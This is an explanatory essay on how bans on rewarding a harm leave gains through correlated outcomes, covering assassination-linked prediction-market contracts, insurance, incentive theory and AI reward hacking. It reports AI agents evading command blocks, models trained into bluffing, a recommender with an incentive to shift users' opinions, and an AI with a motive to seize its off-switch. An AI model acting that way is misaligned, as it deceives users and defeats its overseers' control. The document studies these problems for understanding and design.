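# Bans on rewarding harm, and the correlated outcomes that can undo them

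## How a ban on rewarding a harm can leave the reward in place

A harm exclusion rule forbids or cancels payment tied to a named harm. Legislators, insurers, exchanges and AI developers write such rules, mostly because a person who gets paid when something bad happens has a motive to make it happen. But harms tend to come with other outcomes. The killing of a leader can bring down a government, and a fire set by a homeowner can look much like one caused by bad wiring. If people can still be paid for those outcomes, the motive may remain.

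Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events, offered a contract on Ali Khamenei leaving office as Iran's Supreme Leader. After Khamenei was killed, Kalshi settled the contract at the last price before his death and then wrote its treatment of deaths into its rulebook, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. Similarly, a fire insurer refuses to pay an owner who burned down the insured house, and a developer training an AI model gives no reward for an answer that deceives the user.

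In each case, another outcome still brings a reward. Another contract may pay if the leader's government falls, the insurer pays for accidental fires, and the AI model receives reward when users rate an answer highly, which they may do because the answer misled them. A correlated outcome is one that still brings a reward and tends to occur with the excluded harm. A pathway is a causal chain by which the harm leads to the reward.

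### Event contracts, moral hazard and proxy rewards

An event contract is a tradable contract that pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event occurs. The research institute Brookings gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if the New York Knicks win basketball's NBA Finals and nothing if they lose. Buying it at 50 cents amounts to an even-odds bet. Traders set the price by continuously buying and selling, as the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026) explains, and people read that price as a rough probability of the event.

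Exchanges that specialise in such contracts are called prediction markets, and they have grown quickly. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates them in the United States, and its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) puts 2025 trading volume on the exchanges registered with it at more than $25 billion. Settlement is the decision on what each side of a contract receives. In a last-price settlement, which Kalshi used for the Khamenei contract, the exchange pays holders the last market price before an excluded event, instead of the full sum or nothing.

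Moral hazard is the change in people's behaviour when a contract pays them for, or protects them from, a loss they can influence. The term began in the insurance industry, as Molk notes in *Playing with Fire*, and economists have since applied it to other markets. In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, Macey and Enriques (2026) give a fire policy for 200% of the house's value as an example of a contract the law does not allow.

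Some invented figures show why. Take a house worth $200,000 with a $400,000 policy that excludes arson. An owner who burns it down loses the house and collects $400,000 whenever the insurer cannot prove arson. Leaving aside prison, the fire pays on average unless the insurer proves arson at least half the time. Had the policy been for $200,000, the owner could at best have broken even. The arson exclusion is the same in both policies, and only in the second does it leave nothing to gain. (The related requirement of insurable interest, that a policyholder would lose something by the loss of the insured person or thing, keeps strangers out of such contracts altogether.)

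A proxy reward is a measurable score that developers train an AI system on in place of what they want from it. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) lists some common ones, including user ratings for helpful conversation and passing automated tests for working code. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) count a score as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true goal over the situations and actions that arise under a "base policy", meaning some ordinary way of behaving.

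Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that defeat the designers' purpose. In an early example that Rogero retells, a boat in a racing game sped in circles collecting bonus items and never finished the race. Laidlaw and colleagues add a threshold, counting it as reward hacking when a system trained on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy did.

### What a person can still earn by causing the harm

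The remaining gain is what someone able to cause the harm can still expect to earn by causing it once the rule is in force. For a one-dollar event contract the formula is short:

remaining gain per contract = probability of the paid outcome once someone causes the harm − price paid

Suppose an exchange lists a contract on the death of a country's leader for $0.20. Someone who intends to kill the leader buys 100,000 contracts for $20,000. When the leader dies, the contracts pay $100,000, a gain of $80,000.

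The exchange now bans contracts on the leader's death but still lists one on "regime change" in the same country, at 0.25. The would-be killer judges that the death would raise the probability of regime change to 0.50. Buying 100,000 of these contracts costs $25,000 and returns $50,000 on average, so the ban still leaves an average gain of $25,000. This bet is riskier than the first. Half the time the killer ends up $75,000 ahead, and half the time the regime survives its leader and the killer loses the whole $25,000. The ban would be a real deterrent to a person who needs certainty, but less of one to a person who can afford to lose or who wanted the leader dead anyway.

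The calculation leaves out the cost of the crime and the risk of punishment. It also assumes that buying does not move the price, but on a real exchange an order for 100,000 contracts would use up the cheapest offers and push the price up. If the buyer paid 0.35 on average, the gain would fall to $15,000, and at 0.50 it would vanish. The assumption matters more as the order grows. To make the original $80,000 on the regime-change contract, the killer would need 320,000 contracts and a stake of $80,000, and in a thinly traded market there may not be that many for sale near 0.25.

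In *Trading on Violence*, the economist Rajiv Sethi points out that last-price settlement can still reward someone who has inside information or the power to influence the event. That person can trade in ways that sharply raise the price beforehand, and the exchange then pays out at the raised price. Sethi expects the profits to be lower than under full payment but thinks they could still be substantial.

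### Why the harm and the paid outcome go together

The 0.50 in the example is the probability of regime change once somebody kills the leader. This probability can differ a lot from how often regimes have fallen in years when leaders died, because two outcomes can be correlated for different reasons.

The harm may cause the paid outcome, as when a leader dies, the generals quarrel over the succession, and the government collapses. Or both may share a cause. A lost war makes a leader's death and the regime's fall more likely, even if neither affects the other. The two could also have coincided by chance, which is plausible when the record covers only a few countries and leaders' deaths. Someone can still gain by causing the harm only if the harm causes the outcome, because killing a leader would not bring about the lost war or make the coincidence recur.

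Past data alone do not separate these cases, and a learner trained on such data can go badly wrong. Rogero cites a study by Zech and colleagues of models trained to detect pneumonia on chest scans. The models had learned to recognise scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Hospital and disease were correlated in the training data, presumably because the hospitals took in different kinds of patients. Moving a healthy patient to another hospital would have changed the model's prediction without giving the patient pneumonia.

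A correlation can also break down once someone exploits it. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true goal was a short total commute, and average speed was a sensible proxy because higher speeds went with shorter commutes under ordinary driving. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes were worse than under the base policy. Presumably, a weak correlation can also become stronger when someone tries to exploit it. If most leaders in the historical record died of natural causes with a successor in place, their deaths would show little connection with regime change, and a rule writer relying on that record would underestimate the probability of regime change after a murder.

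### Removed, reduced or relabelled

A ban on rewarding a harm may remove the gain from causing it, reduce that gain, or leave it in place under another name. In the last case, called relabelling, the same conduct is still rewarded under a different description, claim code, contract or measure. Adding two more contracts to the invented exchange shows how these outcomes differ.

| Contract | Price | Probability once someone kills the leader | Gain on 100,000 contracts |
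|---|---|---|---|
| The leader dies (banned) | 0.20 | 1.00 | $80,000 before the ban |
| The leader leaves office for any reason | 0.40 | 1.00 | $60,000 |
| Regime change | 0.25 | 0.50 | $25,000 |
| The national football team wins a cup | 0.30 | 0.30 | $0 |

If the football contract is the only other one on the exchange, the ban removes the gain. If the regime-change contract is listed, the ban reduces the gain to less than a third and moves what is left to that contract. If the "leaves office" contract is listed, the ban does little except relabel the gain. The killer is still certain to win, but each contract costs more because it also pays on a resignation. A ban can therefore reduce the gain and relabel what remains. A regulator who counted only payments on death contracts would find zero in every row and could mistake the ban for a complete success.

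AI developers face the same problem when they block one way of cheating without changing how they score the AI. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub, the code-hosting site, the team's AI agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

Commentators disagree about how far an exclusion should reach beyond the harm it names. Whether the US rule that the CFTC approved in December 2026 applies to a contract depends on what the contract settles on, as EconoTimes reported in *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). Sethi quotes Sean Guillory and Dan Zimmermann, who say that nearly every market on who stays in control or appears in public "is technically an assassination market". Macey and Enriques would refuse a contract on a biological attack on Israel, but write that one predicting regime change in Iran "seems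 unproblematic". They ask whether a contract systematically puts people who can affect the outcome in a position to profit from doing so, and they worry most about narrow events that one person controls, such as a single pitch in a baseball game.

Much of this dispute depends on how much one death would raise the probability of regime change, which neither piece estimates. If the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.27, a killer who holds 100,000 contracts gains $2,000, and Macey and Enriques look right. If it rises to 0.50, the killer gains $25,000, and they look too relaxed. A regulator could ban every contract with any link to a death, but that would also eliminate forecasts, which Macey and Enriques consider the main benefit of these markets.

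### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal theory can prove whether a rule brings the remaining gain to zero under stated assumptions, but it can't supply the 0.27 or the 0.50, which are facts about a particular country. Rule writers can use published arguments to find pathways they missed, and criminal cases can establish that someone tried one. But a short list of cases is weak evidence of safety, because it would omit killers who profited undetected.

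Live prediction markets leave detailed records of who bought what and when. Sethi describes six accounts, all opened shortly before the US strikes on Iran, that made $1.2 million from contracts on the date of the strikes. But a trader who had only heard about the strikes would leave the same record as one who could influence them, and Macey and Enriques stress that trading data alone cannot establish how a trader got an advantage. The data are even less able to show whether the money motivated the act.

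Insurance and credit law has a much longer history. A British statute against wagers on strangers' lives dates from 1774. Statutes and judgments are good evidence of what lawmakers feared and which contracts they chose to void, but legal texts don't show whether fewer people died as a result.

Natural experiments with a good comparison group are the strongest evidence available on how people respond to a real ban. A government stops paying for some harm on a known date, and researchers compare the places or patients affected by the change with those that were not. But the people who lose the payment often also keep the records, so recorded harm may fall because they have relabelled it.

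Experiments on AI training allow tighter control, because the researcher can change the reward and hold the rest fixed. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) rewarded language models for judging whether a program had a bug. The verdict "correct" earned a fixed reward without being checked. The verdict "buggy" earned a different reward, but only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. A model could therefore bluff by calling a buggy program "correct", and it would always earn the reward. If a model finds a failing input three times in four, arithmetic suggests that the reward for the honest verdict must be more than a third larger than the reward for the bluff for honesty to survive training. Across their tasks, no run above that kind of threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly every time.

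The researchers also ran a control that would be hard to arrange with people, in which they rewarded the honest verdict at random, at the same average rate. Below the threshold, every run with random rewards collapsed into bluffing, while some runs with real checking recovered. The models were small and worked on logic puzzles, short programs and school mathematics, and the researchers deliberately left the bluff unchecked. The experiments show that a reward of this shape can train a model to bluff, but not how often commercial training contains one.

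Deployed AI systems provide real examples, but outsiders can seldom see the reward behind the behaviour. In April 2026, however, OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins. As Rogero recounts, the company had built a reward to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and this reward turned out to score answers higher when they mentioned mischievous creatures.

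## Theory: when paying for one outcome also pays for a harm

A farmer buys insurance that pays out when a nearby weather station records too little rain. Over thirty years the payouts and the farm's crop failures have coincided closely, with a correlation of 0.9. The farmer still gains nothing by letting the crop die, because neglecting a field does not change the rainfall. The payout would be the same and the harvest would be gone. (Insurers sell real policies of this kind, called index insurance.)

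Now suppose nobody has ever tried to kill a certain country's leader. Even decades of data on its currency can't show a correlation between the currency's value and such a killing. A speculator who expects a killing to knock 15% off the currency can sell $1 million of it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. If the leader is killed and the currency falls as expected, the speculator makes about $150,000. A regulator who screened for past correlations would flag the farmer's policy but approve the currency trade.

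As with regime change, causation is what matters. The speculator can affect both the harm and the payment, while the farmer can affect only the harm. Gibbons (2001) makes a similar point about bonuses in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a survey of incentive theory, and credits it to the economist George Baker. A division's accounting earnings and the company's share price may be highly correlated because the business cycle affects both. But that correlation is a poor guide to what a bonus tied to earnings will make a manager do. Earnings reflect only short-run actions, so the manager has a reason to neglect the long-run actions that also affect the share price.

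### Paying for one task among several

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed the standard model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, partly to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage. In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer cannot see the effort, only some signals of it, and may have no signal for certain tasks. The wage is a fixed sum plus a rate for each signal. The worker puts more effort into each task until the burden of a little more equals the extra pay for it.

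The tasks affect one another through the worker's costs. Suppose a school pays teachers for test scores. Time spent on the basic skills in the test is time not spent on creative thinking, which the test does not measure. If the test has no measurement error, the best rate to pay is:

best rate for test scores = B1 − B2 × C12 / C22

B1 and B2 are the values of a little more effort on the tested and untested skills. C12 is how much the marginal cost of effort on one rises with effort on the other, and C22 is how fast the marginal cost of teaching the untested skills rises with effort on them. When the two sets of skills compete for the teacher's time, C12 is positive and the best rate falls, possibly to zero.

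Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove an extreme version about a home contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose attention to detail cannot. The contractor enjoys working up to a point and will divide those hours however the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, moves all of the contractor's effort to punctuality, because the contractor minds only the total effort, not how it is divided. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, the homeowner does better with a fixed price than with any such bonus.

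The same formula applies when the second activity is a harm, which makes B2 negative. If the paid work competes with the harm for time, paying more for the work crowds out the harm, and the best rate is higher than B1. If the paid work makes the harm easier, C12 is negative and the best rate is lower than B1. Paying a night guard for extra patrols could reduce or increase theft, because the guard has less time to steal but also sees what is worth taking.

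### Calculating the harm from the paid measure

In Baker's version, published in 2002 and simplified by Gibbons, the trouble lies in the measure. A courier firm makes a convenient example, with invented figures. The courier chooses how much to drive (a1) and how often to run red lights (a2). The firm pays a bonus b on a measure that the two actions raise by g1 and g2 per unit. Effort costs the courier ½a1² + ½a2², so the courier maximises:

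b(g1·a1 + g2·a2) − ½a1² − ½a2²

One more unit of driving earns the courier b·g1 and costs a1, so the courier drives until a1 = b·g1. By the same reasoning, a2 = b·g2. Effort is therefore proportional to the vector g = (g1, g2), which gives the effect of one unit of each action on the paid measure.

Adding a harm takes one more line. Let h = (h1, h2) be the accidents that each action causes per unit. Then:

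harm = h1·a1 + h2·a2 = b(g1·h1 + g2·h2) = b × g·h

Suppose only running red lights causes accidents, so that h = (0, 1). At first the firm pays for parcels delivered on time and adds a bonus for fast trips, which gives g = (1, 1). It then scraps the bonus, but g only falls to (1, 0.6) because running lights still helps parcels arrive on time. Finally, it pays per parcel regardless of arrival time, and g becomes (1, 0).

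The table also gives the best bonus when a unit of driving is worth 1 to the firm and an accident costs 1. In general the best bonus is f·g / g·g, where f is the vector of true values, here (1, −1). Baker writes this as the length of f divided by the length of g, times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine measures distortion. It is 1 when the paid measure and the true value point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

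| What the firm pays for | g | Harm at a bonus of 1 | Best bonus | Net gain at the best bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-time parcels and fast trips | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On-time parcels | (1, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Parcels at any time | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Scrapping the fast-trip bonus removes 40% of the harm. But a firm that counts the cost of accidents would also want to cut the bonus to 0.29, which would eliminate most of the useful driving. The remaining harm of 0.6 wipes out nearly nine-tenths of the gain available in the last row.

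The harm falls in exact proportion only because of the quadratic cost. For an all-or-nothing crime such as murder, where the risk and guilt are fixed, a smaller gain may deter some people completely and others not at all. The ban on death contracts in the earlier example cut the killer's average gain from $80,000 to $25,000. That would have stopped someone who needed $50,000 to commit the murder, but not someone who needed $10,000.

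Gibbons points out that the cost function also leaves out any interaction between the actions. Suppose long hours make a courier careless, and so make running lights easier. We can represent this by subtracting 0.5·a1·a2 from the cost. Under the payment per parcel, g = (1, 0), the courier now drives 1.33 units and runs lights 0.67 units. That is more running of lights than in the second row of the table, even though the firm pays nothing for it.

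A different problem arises when the useful action itself causes some of the harm. Every extra hour on the road brings some accidents, even with careful driving, so a more realistic h might be (0.2, 1). Paying per parcel then leaves a harm of 0.2. The best bonus with this measure is 0.8, which produces 0.8 units of driving and 0.16 of accidents, for a net gain of 0.32. The firm could eliminate the harm by paying nothing for driving, but then nobody would deliver any parcels and it would lose that gain.

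If the firm can observe how carefully people drive, its better option is to set g = (1, −0.2), so that pay falls with running lights and rises with extra caution (which counts as a negative amount of running lights). The courier then drives a full unit and takes just enough extra care to bring accidents to zero, for a net gain of 0.48. So if the firm can measure care, a small payment against the harm can do better than either ignoring it or giving up the useful work.

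Knowing g is often the hard part, and the person being paid may know it better than the payer. In an example from a recent multitask model, presented in *Misaligned Agents* (2026), a chief executive who knows the firm's production processes can foresee how a particular cut in emissions would affect both profits and the firm's environmental scores. Strong incentives lead the executive to use this knowledge, including for cuts that improve the scores more than the environment. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same theory to AI alignment, where it considers the structure of the performance metric "uniquely transparent". If so, a developer might be able to estimate g·h before training, though only for harms the developer has thought to measure.

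### Tracing a path through the harm

Sometimes nobody can put numbers on g and h, but people do know roughly what causes what. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams. A diagram has a node for the decision, a node for the reward and nodes for whatever else matters, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. For the killer who bets on regime change, part of it looks like this:

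decision → leader's death → regime change → payment

A ban on death contracts removes a second arrow, which ran straight from the death to the payment. The chain above remains.

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by imagining an agent that already decides optimally. They ask whether its expected reward would change if a different decision affected one variable, X, while everything else carried on as before. If it would, for every optimal way of deciding, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. The control is instrumental because it is a means of getting reward.

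They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward. If no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision doesn't change X. If no path leads from X to the reward, changing X doesn't change the reward. In either case, the decision can't change the expected reward through X. They also show that wherever the full path exists, the relationships along it can be chosen so that the decision affects the reward through X. Whether the incentive exists in a particular case depends on the actual numbers.

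This distinguishes the two opening examples. Arrows run from rain to both the crop and the farmer's payout, which explains the correlation of 0.9, but no path leads from the crop to the payout. A farmer who can tamper with the rain gauge has another path to the payout, but it doesn't pass through the crop. In the currency case, a path runs from the decision through the death and the exchange rate to the speculator's profit, even though it does not appear in any past data.

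Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to an AI system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. For example, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. The proposed fix is to reward the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions has no effect on the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would click with their original opinions, not with opinions changed by weeks of such posts.

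*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects the same kind of path to intention. On its definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its goal, so it cannot intend an outcome that has no path to the reward. The paper mentions that such diagrams can be used for path-specific objectives, which aim to remove the incentive along chosen paths.

Harm can also happen with no path from it to the reward. A factory earns money for its output and dumps its waste in a river because that is the cheapest place to put it:

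decision → output → payment

decision → dead fish

Even if every profitable plan kills the fish, the owner earns nothing from their deaths. Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave such side effects out of their definition. A rule that cancelled payment for dead fish would change nothing, because the owner receives none. The careless courier, who ran lights but earned nothing by doing so, was in much the same position.

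A fine for each dead fish would make the factory's income depend on fish deaths, giving the owner a reason to keep them down. But if inspectors count only the fish that float past a monitoring station, the fine depends on that count, and the owner also has a reason to collect dead fish upstream.

The diagrams don't show how strong an effect is, which Everitt and colleagues list as a limitation. A killing that barely raised the probability of regime change would have the same diagram as one that doubled it. Ignoring paths that carry only a small reward can be a serious mistake, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows with an example. An AI agent is supposed to reach a final goal worth a large reward M, passing through an intermediate step that is useful only as a means. The proxy reward gives the agent a little for the step itself, so it can collect an average of M/20 per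 period by staying there. If it reaches the final goal, it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it gets another chance. If that wait lasted a hundred periods, the agent would average only about M/100 per period by reaching the goal, so it does better by staying at the intermediate step.

### What happens to a harm the reward leaves out

The factory caused its side effect because that was convenient, but stronger optimisation can make such damage systematic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove this for a simple model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, while a robot maximises a proxy that counts only some of them. The attributes draw on limited resources, so once these are used up, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.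 The model represents a harm as the loss of something good, so for the river the attribute would be clean water rather than dead fish.

Their first theorem assumes that the proxy rises with every attribute it counts and that the robot's optimisation settles on a final state. Under these assumptions, every uncounted attribute ends up at its floor. If clean water were still above its floor in the final state, the robot could give up a little of it and use the freed resources for more output. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not be final.

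That may or may not be a disaster. In their example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement quality, weighted equally, produces about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. That is worse than 20, but still an improvement if the total started below 14.1.

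A second theorem describes when optimising a proxy leads to disaster. Its main condition is, loosely, that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, fully optimising the proxy will eventually take the person's well-being below any given level, however low, if an attribute the proxy leaves out can fall far enough. This holds however the robot optimises.

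For a rule writer, the result means that leaving a harm out of the reward may not protect against it. If preventing the harm uses up money, time or attention, a strong optimiser has an incentive to put less into prevention. Penalising the harm gives the optimiser a reason to prevent it, but this may not be enough, because the penalty can have the wrong size or shape. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on this model and finds conditions under which a proxy can be fully catastrophic even when the agent cares about all the same attributes as humans do.

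Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to have the robot keep every uncounted attribute unchanged, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. But designers would have to protect a large set of things they may not be able to list. The second is for a person to keep updating the proxy so that it counts whatever matters most at the moment. This is guaranteed to work only if the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can react.

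The theorems apply only when the rewarded outcome and the omitted one depend on shared resources. They fit a river or a hospital's cleaning budget well, but not a leader's life on an exchange that lists only a football contract, because killing the leader would free up nothing that helps anyone win the bet. Leaving the leader's life out of the payout formula therefore doesn't make the leader less safe. Real optimisers also tend to stop well short of the limit that the proofs assume.

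### When two rewards never disagree

To avoid the risk of leaving a harm out of the reward, a designer can penalise it, but must then choose the size of the penalty. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that a designer who wants a complete guarantee has little room for error. It compares two reward functions over a set of policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total of one reward and lowers that of the other. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and a policy change that improves the proxy reward can never make the true result worse.

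Stochastic policies may choose among actions at random, in any proportions. According to the abstract, two reward functions can be unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. The exact theorem also allows the case where they rank all policies identically. A constant reward is useless for training because every policy scores the same. So a useful, unhackable proxy must rank every pair of policies the same way the true reward does.

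The proof relies on a policy's expected total being linear. The total is found by multiplying the reward for each combination of situation and action by how often the policy leads to it, with later visits counting for less, and adding the results. Each reward function is thus a fixed vector. Because stochastic policies can vary continuously, a designer can't rule out small shifts in these frequencies in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two reward vectors point in the same direction when restricted to those shifts, some shift raises one total and lowers the other. In Baker's terms, the cosine must be exactly 1 to prevent this.

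The courier firm is an example, if its true reward is (1, −1) for driving and running red lights and the courier can vary both freely. If the firm leaves out accidents, the proxy is (1, 0). Adding 1 unit of driving and 2 of running lights then raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1. If the firm instead includes a penalty of 0.9, which is slightly too small, adding 1 unit of driving and 1.05 of running lights raises the proxy by 0.055 and lowers the true reward by 0.05. Both proxies are hackable, and the theorem does not distinguish them. But without the penalty, any increase in driving raises the proxy, no matter how much running lights increases. With the penalty, the proxy rises only if the courier adds less than about 1.11 units of running lights per unit of driving. I see the theorem's failure to distinguish these cases as a limit of the definition, not a reason to give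 up on penalties.

 The yes-or-no question hides most of what a firm would want to know, which is how much damage can slip past the penalty.

The result also covers policies that are nearly optimal and policies that are nearly deterministic, but not finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, and the robot must either clean a room or not, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth more. If the robot can act randomly, even the first proxy is hackable. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on that proxy and 1.5 on the true reward, while one that cleans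 only the attic scores 1 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

For finite sets of policies, they prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. To construct one, they gradually change the true reward and stop when two policies are tied, just before their ranking reverses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line.

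*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result to mistaken beliefs about what actions cause. Even with the right reward, an AI system that plans with a faulty model of the world may prefer a policy that is worse in reality. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues is a special case of this result, but their reassuring result for finite sets does not carry over to faulty world models. The courier firm could therefore set the right penalty for accidents and still get bad driving from an AI system that misjudges what causes them.

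None of this means that hacking will happen. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it also counts policies that training is unlikely to find, namely excellent ones that score badly on the proxy. They note, for example, that an AI agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. The base-policy definition by Laidlaw and colleagues is less strict, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) observes.

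Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who rely on reward must limit either the available policies or how hard the system optimises. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly treat restrictions on what a worker may do as a substitute for incentive pay when performance is hard to measure. The courier firm could fit its vans with a device that stops them at red lights. If running red lights were the only cause of accidents, the firm could then leave accidents out of the bonus.

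## Theory: settlement and reward rules meant to cancel the gain from a harm

To deter its traders from causing a harm, an exchange has to rely on what its contracts pay once somebody has caused it. It can't physically stop them, as the courier firm can with its vans.

In an invented example, a contract pays a dollar if a country's leader leaves office this year. Traders agree on a probability of 0.15 that somebody will kill the leader, 0.05 that the leader will leave some other way, such as by resigning, and 0.80 that the leader will stay. Each "yes" contract has a matching "no", and the two always pay one dollar in total, so their prices also add up to a dollar. For simplicity, there are no fees and nobody minds risk.

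### Four ways to settle the same contract

If the exchange pays the full dollar after a killing, a "yes" contract is worth 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. A killing raises that to 1, so "yes" holders gain 0.80 per contract.

Suppose the exchange pays "yes" holders only for peaceful exits. The price of "yes" drops to 0.05 and a killing makes it worthless, but the "no" contract now pays a dollar after a killing. "No" costs 0.95, so its holder gains 0.05. That gain is small because a peaceful exit is unlikely, and it grows as a peaceful exit becomes more likely. If the leader announces a resignation for next month, "yes" might rise to 0.90 and "no" fall to 0.10. Someone who bought "no" at that price would gain 0.90 if the leader were killed before the resignation took effect.

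A third option is to cancel the bets and refund what each person paid. A new buyer who pays p gets p back after a killing, so the fair price is about 0.059, the solution to p = 0.15p + 0.05. This buyer gains nothing from a killing. But someone who bought at 0.50, when the leader looked weaker, can now sell for only about 0.06. A killing would refund the full 0.50, which is 0.44 more than selling would bring. It is also 0.375 more than the average value of holding the bet, which is 0.125 because someone else may do the killing. Refunds therefore give a motive to anyone whose bet has lost value.

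Last-price settlement pays every holder the market price just before the killing, regardless of what they paid. The fair price solves the same equation and is again about 0.059. A killing turns a contract worth 0.059 into 0.059 in cash. The person who bought at 0.50 has already lost the difference and can't recover it by killing anyone.

| What "yes" pays after a killing | Fair price of "yes" | Who gains from a killing | Gain per contract |
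|---|---|---|---|
| The full dollar | 0.20 | "Yes" holders | 0.80 |
| Nothing | 0.05 | "No" holders | 0.05 |
| The holder's purchase price | 0.059 for a new buyer | Holders who paid more than today's price | 0.44 if they paid 0.50 |
| The last market price | 0.059 | Nobody | 0 |

The general point takes two lines of algebra. Let p be the price just before the harm and v the amount that "yes" pays after it:

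gain to a "yes" holder = v − p

gain to a "no" holder = (1 − v) − (1 − p) = p − v

The two sides' gains sum to zero, so one side gains unless v equals p, and no choice of v makes both lose. The exchange could make both lose by keeping the dollar after a killing, but then honest traders would lose their money too, and the exchange would profit from the killing.

Last-price settlement also changes what the price means. The price of 0.059 is 0.05 / 0.85, the probability that the leader leaves office given that nobody kills the leader. Someone who wants to know whether the leader will still be in office in December needs the total probability of leaving, 0.20, which this market no longer supplies.

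### When the last price is the wrong price

The algebra compares v with a price at which holders could sell, and it assumes that traders understood the rule, which they may not have. As Sethi notes, Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, where traders bet in cryptocurrency, both listed contracts on Khamenei being "out as Supreme Leader" but treated his death differently. Traders who bought on the cheaper exchange and sold on the more expensive one risked substantial losses.

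In the invented example, such a trader buys "yes" at $0.059 under last-price settlement and sells it at $0.20 under full payment, apparently locking in $0.14. If a killing follows, the first contract returns $0.059 and the second costs the trader $1, for a net loss of $0.80. Until a killing happens, such trades push the price of the last-price contract up towards $0.20, so the price includes the chance of a killing for which the contract will never fully pay.

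Someone with a few contracts can sell them at the inflated price, so a killing would add nothing to their gain. But selling 100,000 contracts would push the price back down, whereas a killing would settle all of them at 0.20 at once. The rule therefore removes the gain only on contracts that the holder could have sold at the last price.

Sethi objects that a person with advance knowledge or control can exploit the same gap on purpose by pushing the price up first. Suppose a would-be killer quietly buys 100,000 contracts at an average of $0.06, then rushes to buy another 20,000 at an average of $0.18, driving the price to $0.30. All 120,000 contracts cost $9,600. If the killing comes while the price is still $0.30, the exchange pays the killer $36,000, a gain of $26,400.

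Manipulators usually have trouble keeping a price up. In the model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), traders see that a manipulated price is too high, and their later trades partly reverse the increase. More traders should make a market harder to manipulate. But the killer chooses when the killing happens and needs the price to stay high only until then. The late, expensive purchases also cost the killer nothing, because the exchange settles them at the final price.

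The pull back towards a fair price also weakens as a killing becomes more likely, just when the price is about to determine the settlement. Suppose an ordinary trader pays 0.50 for the contract and the price stays there. If the probability of a killing is 0.15, the trader has overpaid by 0.375 on average. If it is 0.90, the trader has overpaid by only about 0.04, because they will very probably get the 0.50 back.

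An exchange could settle at the average price over the past week, which would cost more to manipulate. But the average can differ from the current price even without manipulation. If the cabinet turns against the leader and "yes" jumps from 0.06 to 0.40, the weekly average might still be 0.10, and "no" holders would gain 0.30 if the leader were killed. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which contracts settle on an asset's price in another market. Manipulators of these contracts take money from ordinary traders and make the asset's price less informative.

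Even a perfect last price protects only the contract it applies to. The regime-change contract from the earlier example would still bring the killer an average of $25,000. The exchange could freeze that contract too, but it has no power over the country's currency or contracts on other exchanges.

### Compensating an AI system for being switched off

AI safety researchers arrived at much the same equation while working on a different problem. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of defection. This gives the system a reason to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong asked what would change if the system were indifferent to the explosion.

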